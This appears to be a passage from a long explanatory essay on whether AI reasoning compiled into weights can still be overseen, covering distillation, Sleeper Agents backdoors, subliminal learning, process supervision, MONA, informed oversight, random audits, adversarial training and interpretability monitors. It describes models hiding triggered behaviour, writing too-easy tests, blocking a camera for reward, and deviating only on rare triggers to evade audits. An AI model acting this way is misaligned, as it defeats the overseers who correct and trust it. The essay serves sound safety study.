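For Qwen, the probes detected the first value and the final answer but little in between. Yu concludes that Qwen relies on experience instead of working through the steps. That conclusion is less secure because the probes examined only the last token of the question. Qwen may have worked out each value as it read the equation and stored it at an earlier token. Its trouble with reversed equations fits this explanation, since "A = B − 1" then comes before any information about B, and a token can draw only on earlier ones.

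Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) found results stored at earlier tokens in this way in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on similar problems with one to five steps, using only questions and answers. When the premises always followed the order of calculation, the model solved every test problem of these lengths. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had seen neither length in training. Patching showed that intermediate results collected at the end of each premise and passed to the next. The model could no longer solve the problems when it could attend only to the current premise, but accuracy quickly recovered when it could also attend to the previous one.

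When the researchers shuffled the premises in the training data, the same kind of network failed to learn the steps. Instead, it combined the numbers without working out the letters, and did poorly when a letter had a minus sign in front of it. This shortcut suits shuffled premises because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in leading language models of the time when they answered without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on chained lookups suggests that newer models may do better, but that is a different task, and a score alone doesn't show how the model reached its answers.

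Lin's networks had no written working to imitate, so they aren't a test of whether a student copies its teacher's steps. They do show that the arrangement of the training data can determine whether the same network learns a general procedure or a shortcut for the same arithmetic. A developer who wants to use the slow process as a description of the compiled model would have to test that model on rearranged questions as well as on new examples in the familiar format.

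### Do motives survive compilation?

If compilation can drop a procedure's steps, it might also drop unwanted reasoning, such as a plan to deceive the developers. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, explores a version of this idea for addressing misalignment, where a model has aims or tendencies that its developers don't want. Redwood proposes training a weaker model, which the developers have reason to trust, to imitate a stronger one that they don't trust.

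The argument depends on how freely developers can choose the training examples. To build the strong model, they may have to use whatever tasks improve its abilities, including some that teach it to exploit flaws in the scoring. They can then have it produce examples for a student model on tasks they choose, and remove any that look suspicious. If the unwanted motive came from tasks the student never sees, the student might learn the skills without it. The student might also end up predicting what several different scheming models would do, instead of pursuing one consistent plan. Some of those schemers would make mistakes that developers could catch.

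Redwood Research considers such techniques "mildly to moderately promising" and describes several ways they could fail. The filter may miss subtle bad examples. Training may favour scheming for reasons unrelated to bad examples. Even harmless outputs may contain enough information about the teacher for the student to develop a similar internal structure.

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), shows how bad behaviour can outlast the reasoning that accompanied it. The researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to act harmfully. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that this behaviour could survive later safety training, including training on examples meant to provoke it. In some cases, such training taught the models to recognise the trigger better, so they hid the behaviour instead of losing it. Some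 of the models had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, but the behaviour could also persist in versions trained without that written reasoning.

Someone inspecting the compiled version would no longer see the warning sign, even though the model is still dangerous. This result doesn't refute Redwood's proposal, because the researchers deliberately put the harmful behaviour into the training examples, whereas Redwood would try to filter it out. It also doesn't establish that the compiled model still reasons about deception internally, since the model may only have learned to respond to the trigger.

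Subliminal learning is a more direct challenge to filtering. Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the trait, although the data never mentioned it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that such a student may name the cat as its favourite animal and also write replies like "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They did not see it when the teacher and student came from different base models.

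A short calculation suggests why the starting point matters. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and the teacher has since moved a small distance Δ. Let J describe how the outputs on some input respond to small changes in the weights, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimises half the squared difference between the two, its first training step, with learning rate η, is ηJᵀJΔ. The component of this step in the teacher's direction has the sign of

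Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. This guarantee doesn't hold if the two models have different starting points, because their weights then don't correspond. The calculation also holds only for small changes, and it doesn't imply that the student moves far enough to acquire a noticeable trait.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. This explanation is hard to check for the OpenAI models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

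One of Redwood's main examples is distilling abilities that a model gained through reinforcement learning back into the model's own base version, because this takes very little compute. If a shared starting point is what lets hidden traits pass from teacher to student, this case, Redwood's most practical, is also one of the more exposed. Compiled deliberation often involves a shared starting point too. Yu, Xu and colleagues used one model as both teacher and student, and in iterated amplification the model learns from a system built from copies of itself. Developers who filtered every transcript for bad reasoning could still pass on a trait that no reader would find in the text. Using a student from an unrelated base model would reduce this particular risk, but the student might need much more training to match the teacher.

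## Can supervising the process make up for an opaque result?

A developer might not need to read a compiled model's reasoning if the model learned only from reasoning that people could check. This argument has three premises.

1. Every answer the model trains on comes from steps that people can check.
2. The model learns to give those answers.
3. On questions nobody has checked, the model still answers as the slow process would.

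If all three premises hold, the city official with two transit designs gets the verdict that H's deliberation would have produced, and what happens in the activations matters less. Developers can improve the checking and measure how well the model has learned its targets. The third premise is harder to establish because it concerns questions nobody has looked at.

### Sound steps can add up to a bad plan

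Someone who checked every step in a large tree could still miss a fault in how the steps combine. Christiano gives an example in the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). Dai roughly defines a corrigible system as one that tries to help its user and keeps the user in control. Suppose H asks a helper for the fastest way to make the user some toast. A plan that stops the user from interfering might be a correct answer. Christiano would have H ask for the fastest corrigible way, or for each method along with its pros and cons.

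He also points out that a large organisation can have bad aims even if all its members have good ones. He hopes to show that good intentions survive each round of amplification, but concedes that the argument isn't trivial.

Dai's main objection is that low-bandwidth helpers lack some of the knowledge a person would have, including a sense of what the user would mind, so they would take requests too literally. Asked to make some money, a system built from them might hack into a bank without realising that the user would object. Christiano calls this a failure of competence, not of corrigibility, and expects a competent system to avoid it. Either way, the user could get something they would have rejected even if supervisors had approved every step.

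### Small errors can build up over rounds

Iterated amplification also makes the second premise harder to satisfy, because each model learns from a system that contains the previous one. Suppose each new model departs from its teacher on 0.1% of questions, H needs five correct replies, and any wrong reply spoils the verdict. If eₙ is the error rate of A(n), measured against a perfect tree of people, then in this worst case

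eₙ₊₁ = 1 − (1 − eₙ)⁵ + 0.001.

Starting from e₁ = 0.1%, the rate rises to 0.6% for A(2), 3.1% for A(3) and 14.5% for A(4). In practice, H would notice some bad replies, so the real growth should be slower. But a developer who compared A(4) only with its teacher would find a difference of 0.1% and could miss most of the error.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation that developed AI tools for reasoning, made the general case for supervising steps in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They contrast systems built from steps that people understand with systems trained end to end to optimise a measured result. They argue that supervising steps helps with long-range forecasts and policy decisions, where results arrive late or can't be measured, and gives a system less opportunity to exploit flaws in the measure. The transit decision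 is one such case, because its results take ten years to arrive.

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers alone with feedback on reasoning steps, using the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The two produced about as many correct answers, and feedback on final answers needed less labelling. The researchers' best methods reduced the share of wrong answers from 16.8%, the best previous result, to 12.7%. They also reduced mistakes that a check of final answers alone would miss. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a mistake in the reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. To get the lower figure, the researchers needed either human labels for the steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate such labels.

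Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether final answers were right, then used each to pick the best of many solutions to a problem. The table compares both models with taking the most common answer.

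| How the solution was chosen | 500 competition problems | 224 recent exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on steps | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The advantage of step labels was larger on the exam questions, which covered physics, chemistry and mathematics. This is some evidence that checking steps helps a model generalise, though only to questions that resemble its training data.

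Later results weakened the practical case for step labels. DeepSeek-R1 (2025), which learned its reasoning mainly from rewards for correct final answers, solved 97.3% of the same 500 problems. Its developers had also tried reward models that score each step, but reported the attempt as unsuccessful. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct, and the model being trained could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Supervising steps may still produce sounder reasoning, but R1's developers didn't need it to get high scores. People who compile answers from such a model can't claim that anyone approved the steps behind those answers.

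In both the DeepMind and the OpenAI experiments, the model still wrote out its reasoning. Neither group trained a model on the approved solutions with the reasoning removed, so their results don't show whether the benefits of checking would remain after the reasoning is compiled into the weights.

*MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that act over several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step t gets credit for later rewards as well as its own:

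Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later ones. Training can therefore reinforce an early action that prepares a trick whose purpose no overseer sees. MONA drops the later terms and adds an overseer's judgment of whether the action looks like a good idea for the future. If the trick works, the early action gets no credit for it.

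In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy, while MONA prevented this without anyone having to detect the cheating. In another experiment, a simulated agent could block a camera to collect extra reward, and MONA prevented that too.

MONA can't prevent a trick that fits within a single step. If an action is a complete answer from a compiled model, there are no earlier steps for an overseer to approve. MONA removes one reason training might produce hidden plans, but it doesn't reveal whether a model already has such a plan. An overseer who can't foresee an action's effects will also still judge it badly.

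### The overseer has to know what the model knows

An overseer's approval is unreliable if the model has relevant information that the overseer lacks. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem. His initial example was a system rewarded for producing original art. If it copies a painting the overseer has never seen, the overseer may reward the plagiarism. *Informed oversight* (2016) suggests letting the overseer see the system's thought processes as well as its output, but notes that the overseer would then have to understand those processes.

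Christiano later gave a higher-stakes example, in which a system defends a computer network and gets a high reward when its owner concludes that no attack took place. The system can earn this reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would reveal them. The overseer may see every bit that crosses the network and still not understand what the bits do.

One reader asked why the overseer couldn't reject every action it didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are hard to discover, so a system restricted to understood actions would lose to competitors without that restriction. Amplifying the overseer might not solve this problem, because by the time the overseer understood those actions, the system would have found more complicated ones.

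The reader then suggested having the system explain itself. This may not help when the action is bad, since the system has no incentive to point out flaws in its own proposal. A second system could look for flaws, as in debate, but Christiano doubted that hints would be enough when a model knows something through complicated patterns in its training data. The overseer could also study that data, which he thought made the problem "not obviously impossible", but the overseer might not learn as much from it as the model did.

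The reader also pointed out that distillation was supposed to produce a faster but less capable copy of the overseer, so it seemed odd to worry about a copy that knows more. Christiano answered that informed oversight is the step meant to make the overseer more capable, in the sense of knowing every particular thing the model knows. The worry is less obvious if the model only imitates H's answers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes imitation as one of the safer ways to train, because its nearest equivalent to gaming a reward is overfitting to the examples, which is fairly harmless. Some risk remains that the model develops an objective of its own and tries to hide it from the tools people use to examine it. Christiano likewise held that imitation removes the problem of choosing a safe reward but not the problem of what the model learns to pursue internally.

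The overseer also can't use too many resources. If one judgment takes ten times the resources of one answer from the model, Christiano's rule is to consult the overseer on fewer than a tenth of the answers. Oversight then uses fewer resources than running the model, but most of the training answers get no direct supervision.

### Dai's question about the translator

In the discussion of corrigibility, Christiano said that the system would represent knowledge as large trees of messages. A model would work with compressed versions, which a supervisor could unpack. Dai responded with an example in which people break translation into small tasks, and amplification and distillation then produce a network that translates text directly. Dai asked whether that network would be just as opaque as one trained on pairs of sentences.

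Christiano's next reply was about what kind of data structure could represent a sentence's meaning or a person's values. He expected the structure for meaning to resemble the ones linguists use, though probably richer. He didn't say whether anyone could read the translator's weights. Dai noted that Christiano had discussed the transparency of models in a separate post.

Christiano's comments cover only part of Dai's question. A supervisor can unpack a compressed tree because an encoder made it from a tree that existed. The translator's weights may contain no such tree, just as the multiplication network apparently didn't follow the written rows. The distilled translator does have one advantage over a directly trained one, because people can study the small tasks behind its examples. But when it mistranslates a new sentence, they can't see the reason any more directly than they could with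 the directly trained translator.

### Universality

Christiano tried to make the overseer's task precise in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). Let A be a system that answers questions, such as a tree of people, and let C be any simpler computation, such as a training process together with the network it produces. An observer can learn what A believes by asking it. C may not be able to answer, so the observer has to infer its beliefs from what it does. For instance, a chess program's moves might imply that it values a pawn as much as three tempi (turns).

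Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for A's and 𝔼² for C's. A's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

A dominates C if an observer who knows A's estimate has nothing more to learn from C's. Suppose A gives a 70% chance that a transit tunnel goes over budget and C's behaviour implies 40%. If A dominates C, a developer who hears both figures will still put the chance at 70%. If the developer moves to 60%, they must think C's estimate reflects information that A's does not.

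A is universal if it dominates every computation C, with A allowed to grow somewhat larger as C does. Christiano wants this property because it would give developers reason to expect that a plan by C to trick A would fail. The property wouldn't prove that the plan fails, since the definition depends on the observer's beliefs, so a company's engineers might trust their overseer while the company's users don't. Low-bandwidth helpers also can't dominate the beliefs of a person who sees the whole input.

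How hard domination is depends on how C works. If training finds a program that deduces answers from a few rules, an overseer can follow the deductions, see how well the rules explain the past data, and come to trust the rules. If the program instead simulates a room atom by atom, with a person called Alice in it, the simulation may imply a great deal about what Alice will do, but the overseer has to work out which facts about atoms are facts about Alice.

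A critic objected that an overseer who understood everything a model does would in effect be programming it by hand in small steps, which could hardly compete with ordinary machine learning. Christiano replied that the overseer needs the knowledge the model contains, but doesn't need to understand every part of its computation. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet running it is much easier than choosing the line by hand.

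The overseer may also trust a method because it has worked before, and this is where generalisation becomes a problem. Suppose a process has made 1,000 statements that people could check, all of them true. Let G be the hypothesis that it always tells the truth, and B the hypothesis that it tells the truth only where people can check. Both predict the record perfectly, so Bayes' rule gives

P(G | record) / P(B | record) = P(G) / P(B).

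If an overseer started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of G, the odds are still 99 to 1 after 1,000 correct statements or a million. More checking of the same kind rules out many other hypotheses, but it can't distinguish G from B. Christiano thinks B would probably not be catastrophic if the process were merely unreliable elsewhere. The dangerous case is a process that tells the truth to earn trust it means to exploit later. To detect that, the overseer needs information about the process's internals that its statements don't reveal.

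Christiano lists several practical systems that might be universal, including a debate whose participants train together with C and a tree of people with interpretability tools. He doubts that any of them would be universal without further mechanisms. So supervisors trying to make up for a model's opacity still have to find out what the model knows.

### A readable body of knowledge, or a network in its place

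Christiano's *Learning the Prior* (2020) tries to avoid relying on unchecked generalisation. Let D be a set of past questions x with known answers y, and D\* a set of new questions whose answers nobody knows. Ordinary machine learning trains a network on D and hopes that it also does well on D\*. Christiano instead searches for a text z that would help people predict the past answers:

z\* = arg max_z [ log Prior(z) + Σ_{(x,y) in D} log P_H(y | x, z) ].

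Prior(z) is how plausible people find the text before they see the data, and P_H is the probability they give an answer after reading the text. People then use z\* to answer some of the new questions, and a model learns from those answers. Because the training examples now come from D\*, the model faces the same kind of question in training and in use.

For transit, z might contain the claim that tunnels under rivers usually cost 40% more than planned. An official can dispute this claim, or ask whether it still applies after a change in building methods. A network trained on past projects may have learned the same pattern, but nobody can point to the weights that hold it and dispute what they encode.

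A system that relies on a z short enough to read may contain less knowledge than a network trained directly on D. If z is too long to read, a second network, M_z, can represent it and produce any passage on request. People can't inspect M_z, so they depend on amplification or debate to check its output. Christiano defended this arrangement by arguing that the check on z's plausibility could draw on every passage that anyone later uses. But some of those passages would come up only in an exponentially large tree of subquestions, which nobody could read in full.

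Christiano later became less hopeful about compressing such a long text into a network, partly because of obfuscated arguments. An ordinary network's weights already summarize D, so z\* only has to match them and might be about the same size. If z\* had one word for each weight of a 1-billion-weight model, a full-time reader would still need about 32 years to read it at 250 words a minute. He also suspected that a competitive z would have to look rather like a network's weights. If so, a person could have all of z written out and still not understand it.

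### Re-running the slow process on a sample

Developers can also test a compiled model without reading its weights or the knowledge behind them. They let it answer real queries, pick some at random, run the slow process on those, and compare the answers. Because they pick the queries after the model has answered, it can't behave better on the ones they audit.

If a share p of answers deviates from the slow process, n audits find at least one deviation with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the developer needs

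n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a deviation rate of 0.1%, this gives 2,995 audits. The table uses the earlier invented price of $0.10 for each slow answer.

| Share of answers that deviate | Audits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $300 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $2,996 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | $299,573 |

Audits for common deviations take little work and don't require anyone to understand the network. A service with 10,000 queries a day could look for a deviation that occurs in 0.1% of queries by auditing less than a third of one day's queries. To look for one that occurs in one query in a million, it would have to re-run every query for 300 days.

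The slow process is also inconsistent, which adds false alarms. If two runs of it disagree 5% of the time, 2,995 audits will produce about 150 false alarms and three real deviations. Someone has to read the transcripts to tell them apart, which takes about 31 hours if each top-level transcript has six questions and each question takes two minutes. Even then, the transcripts may not show which deviations are real, because the helpers' replies also come from compiled models. If those helpers share the audited model's fault, the slow process may even give the same wrong answer.

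An audit's result also applies only to the mix of queries it sampled. Suppose 2,995 audits find no problems, so the developer concludes with 95% confidence that the problem rate is at most about 0.1%. If the model is then used in a new city where some kinds of query are up to 50 times as common, the rate there could be as high as 5%. For a kind of query that never came up during the audit, the result puts no upper limit on the problem rate.

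A model that deviates only in targeted cases can therefore pass. It might recommend the wrong design only when a certain contractor bids, or only after a certain date. Random audits would almost never include that contractor's bids if they are rare, and could not include queries from after the date until it arrives. Developers can audit important queries more heavily. If all the deviations in a 0.1% total fall within 1% of the queries, one in ten of those queries deviates, and 29 audits there are enough. But somebody has to guess which 1% to examine. An audit may also find the deviation too late, after the city has signed the contract.

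Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes making the penalty larger as detection becomes less likely. If the chance of detecting a forbidden action is q and the penalty is K/q, the expected penalty is

q × K/q = K,

however small q is. An agent that gains less than K from the action then has no reason to take it. The overseer gets a randomly chosen piece of advice, from a set that must contain at least one piece that would expose the action. With a million possible pieces and only one that helps, q is one in a million.

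The scheme depends on the agent understanding the penalty, since it may never experience one. If the agent took the forbidden action a million times in training, there would still be a 37% chance that the overseer never caught it. Saunders also leaves open how to estimate q and how to define a suitable set of advice in general.

### Searching for failures

In adversarial training, a person or another model searches for inputs that make the model being trained behave badly, and developers add those inputs to the training data. This search can find in minutes a rare failure that random audits might miss for years.

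*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested the approach on a system that continues stories. A classifier had to reject any continuation in which somebody gets hurt. With a strict threshold, even the basic classifier reduced the share of injurious continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003% on ordinary stories. The researchers then trained it on failures that people had found, some with the help of a software tool. People could still find new failures afterwards, but the average time they needed rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. Injuries are also easy for a reader to recognise, whereas an adversary that finds a subtly biased transit verdict may not notice the bias.

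Some inputs that would trigger bad behavior are impossible to produce in advance. A model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, the number from the debate example. Until someone factors that number, no adversarial test or audit can include the trigger. Adversarial training can also backfire, as it sometimes did in *Sleeper Agents*.

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) lets the adversary describe a class of inputs instead of producing one, such as "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Training then penalises the model M in proportion to

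P(input belongs to the class in use) × P(M behaves unacceptably | input belongs to the class).

"Unacceptably" covers only the worst behaviour. The approach requires acceptable behaviour on every input, but good performance only on average. Christiano, whose definition of acceptability Hubinger uses, hopes this demand is modest enough that it won't make training much harder.

The second probability is hard to estimate because the overseer can't run the model on inputs that nobody can produce, and has to work out from the model's internal workings what it would do. A cruder version, latent adversarial training, skips the description and changes the activations directly, then trains the model to behave well despite the change. In experiments it usually beat ordinary adversarial training, both on normal inputs and under attack. But some configurations of both methods made a language model with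 planted bad behaviour more responsive to its trigger when the training examples didn't include that trigger. An arbitrary change to the activations may not correspond to any real input, and Hubinger's version avoids that problem only if the overseer can tell what the activations represent.

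## Can interpretability tools read the compiled reasoning?

A city official who wants to question a compiled transit verdict also needs to know what the model's activations represent. The official may have a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain contractor's name affected the verdict, or may want the whole argument: which costs and risks the model considered, how it weighed them, and where it went wrong. Today's interpretability tools are much better at detecting one known property than at recovering an argument.

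### Probes

A linear probe answers a question that somebody chose in advance. If h is a vector of activations, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers train the probe on examples with known answers. For the contractor, they could run the transit model on pairs of bids that differ only in whether the contractor's name appears, mark the cases where the verdict changed, and train the probe to recognise those cases. It is then very cheap to run. A vector of 8,192 numbers needs 8,192 multiplications, while a forward pass through a large model needs billions.

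Researchers test a probe on examples it hasn't seen, and often compare it with a probe on an untrained copy of the network, as Jenner and colleagues did for chess. A probe can pass both tests and still detect something other than what its name suggests. If the contractor bids mostly on tunnels, the probe may have learned to recognise tunnels, and nobody will notice until the contractor bids on a bridge. A probe's output contains no explanation that could be fabricated, but people can read too much into it. A probe also can't detect a problem that nobody thought to label.

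### Lenses and decoders

The logit lens needs no labels. For the activations h_ℓ from layer ℓ, it computes

softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)).

Here norm rescales the vector, the matrix W_U scores every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens relies on middle layers representing information in the same format as the last layer. Where they don't, the top-ranked tokens are often meaningless.

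Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference in format with a tool called the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to the activations at layer ℓ and position t would change the last layer's activations at that position and every later one. They average these effects over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = 𝔼[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t.

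The lens then ranks tokens by softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓh_ℓ)). A token ranks highly if similar activations tend to make the model more likely to write it, now or later. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts the model could put into words in many contexts.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. On other prompts, it showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or planted instructions in a search result. To test whether such concepts affect behaviour, the researchers can swap the parts of an activation that correspond to two words and leave the rest unchanged. When they suppress the activations that the lens reads, which they call the J-space, the model still writes fluently but struggles with more complex internal reasoning.

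This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read reasoning that a model no longer writes down. But most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space, and Anthropic notes that recalling simple facts and using correct grammar don't depend on the J-space. A judgment that training has made automatic might not depend on it either, in which case the lens would be least useful for the most thoroughly compiled skills.

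The Jacobian lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Even a perfect list of words would not show how the model connected them. For example, "tunnel", "cost" and "risk" could come from a model that rejected the tunnel because of its risk or from one that accepted the risk because the tunnel was cheap.

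A decoder can produce whole steps instead of single words. The second network that SIM-CoT trains alongside its wordless reasoner is such a decoder. If z_k is the k-th wordless step and r_k is the corresponding step in a written solution, training raises

log P_decoder(r_k | z_k).

SIM-CoT's training teaches the decoder to translate the model's wordless steps into text and pushes the model to keep those steps readable. CODI's training has no loss term for this, so its wordless steps should be harder to read. But SIM-CoT's decoder is a language model trained on many written solutions, so it can produce a typical step that has little to do with the activations.

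### Detecting whether a model relied on a hint

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared these tools on the same task. They used four versions of Llama 3.2 1B: one that answers immediately, one that writes out its steps, one trained with CODI and one trained with SIM-CoT. The models answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice common-sense questions from ECQA. Some prompts included a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The monitors had to detect whether the hint had changed the answer.

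Let ŷ₁ be the model's answer with the hint and ŷ₀ its answer without it. The correct label for a monitor is

Y = 1 if ŷ₁ ≠ ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ is the hinted answer, and Y = 0 otherwise.

The monitor saw only the run with the hint. The hinted answer was always correct, because a monitor could detect reliance on a wrong hint just by checking whether the model's answer matched it. A model rarely gives a particular wrong answer without a hint.

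The original models did not use hints consistently. CODI's accuracy on mathematics even fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models further on a mix of prompts with and without hints. Afterwards, every model was right more than 93% of the time with a hint, and its accuracy without one had fallen by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The researchers repeated this training three times for each model and saved copies during training, so that they could test the monitors on models that relied on hints to different degrees.

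Some monitors were language models trained to classify either the monitored model's ordinary output or a translation of its wordless steps by the logit lens or the SIM-CoT decoder. Another monitor was a probe on the activations at the answer tokens. It was more elaborate than the linear probe above because it learned which layers and tokens to weight most heavily.

The table shows each monitor's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random case of reliance higher than a random case without reliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. "Familiar" refers to test questions from the datasets used in training, and "new" to questions from two other datasets, SVAMP for mathematics and SIQA for common sense. The familiar scores are calculated from the reported changes, so they may be off by about 0.01.

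| Model | What the monitor reads | Mathematics, familiar | Mathematics, new | Common sense, familiar | Common sense, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Answers at once | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Writes its steps | Steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Writes its steps | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
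| CODI | Logit-lens text | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit-lens text | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoder text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The activation probe did best overall. On mathematics, it did about as well on the models without readable steps as on the model that wrote them out. On common-sense questions, it scored highest on the model that answers at once. For this one property, compiling the reasoning didn't make the model harder to monitor, provided the monitor had access to the activations.

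On mathematics, the written steps helped reveal reliance on a hint because they often contradicted the final answer. The final answer contradicted the last written calculation in 79% of cases where the hint had changed the answer, compared with 4% of the rest. On common-sense questions, the model could easily write a plausible reason for the hinted answer. The chosen option was missing from the reasoning in only 26% of cases where the hint had changed the answer, compared with 7% of the rest. When the researchers created a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with reasoning from random other questions, the text-reading monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

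Translating the wordless steps also had mixed results. On familiar mathematics questions, the logit lens often produced numbers from the correct calculation, which nearly closed the gap with the model that wrote its steps. The purpose-built decoder was barely better than reading the answer alone. On common-sense questions, the decoder produced the same uninformative pattern for every step, beginning with the word "People", and the logit lens produced mostly unreadable fragments.

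The monitors of CODI and SIM-CoT also did much worse on the new common-sense questions. For SIM-CoT, the probe's score fell from 0.78 on familiar questions to 0.53, barely better than guessing. A simple rule that predicted reliance on the hint whenever the answer matched it scored 0.63.

Even the monitors with better AUROCs make many errors. If a monitor's scores for cases with and without reliance followed bell curves of the same width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 that caught 80% of the cases of reliance would also wrongly flag about 17% of the others.

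A monitor could also score well by recognising questions that are hard for the model, without detecting the hint's influence. The hint is always correct, so a model that always repeats it is labelled Y = 1 exactly when it would have got the question wrong without the hint. The probe's decisions depended mostly on the answer token, but Ferreira and colleagues found no other consistent pattern that would explain what it had learned.

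The study covers one small model, two methods of wordless reasoning and one kind of hint, which the researchers trained the models to rely on. Bias that a large model picks up by accident may be harder to find, and networks that repeat their layers may behave differently. Training a model against any readout, whether a probe or a written trace, can make that readout less reliable.

### Recovering a calculation step by step

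Detecting that a model relied on a hint doesn't reveal the rest of its reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe came closer to recovering an argument by searching the wordless steps of CODI and Coconut for complete solutions. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. In a Coconut model based on GPT-2 Small, the logit lens showed 30 at one wordless step, 40 at a later one and 70 at the end. These numbers match the obvious solution, which adds 30 minutes of crosswords to 40 minutes of sudokus to get 70.

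To recover steps without an answer key, the researchers started from the top number at each step. One candidate calculation for the 30 is 10 × 3. If that is correct, changing the 3 in the question to a 4 should turn the 30 into 40. They made three such changes for each candidate, then joined the confirmed steps into a solution that led to the answer.

For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this readout recovered a solution for 93% of the correct answers when each step had to pass one of its three tests, 84% when each step had to pass two, and 67% when each had to pass all three. The share was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Replacing GPT-2 with Llama 3.2 1B reduced the share of recovered solutions by up to 49 points, so a readout that works well on one model may work much less well on another trained by the same method.

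The researchers also had to supply parts of these solutions themselves. The lens rarely showed signs such as "+" or "×", so they had to infer the operations. They then looked for known correct solutions in three of the four models. They found one for 65% to 71% of the correct answers if they could take numbers from the question, but for only 8% to 17% if every number had to appear in the wordless steps. They also found correct solutions for 24% to 36% of the wrong answers, alongside a more prominent incorrect solution.

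Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the solutions they recovered caused the answers. They also suspect that the steps are readable because CODI and Coconut learned from written solutions, and that models which learn to reason without words from the start may be harder to read. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) is stricter, arguing that wordless steps should count as hidden computational states, not hidden explanations, until controls and causal tests support an interpretation. Even the results of those tests can fit several explanations, and a wrong interpretation could lead auditors to monitor the wrong part of the network.

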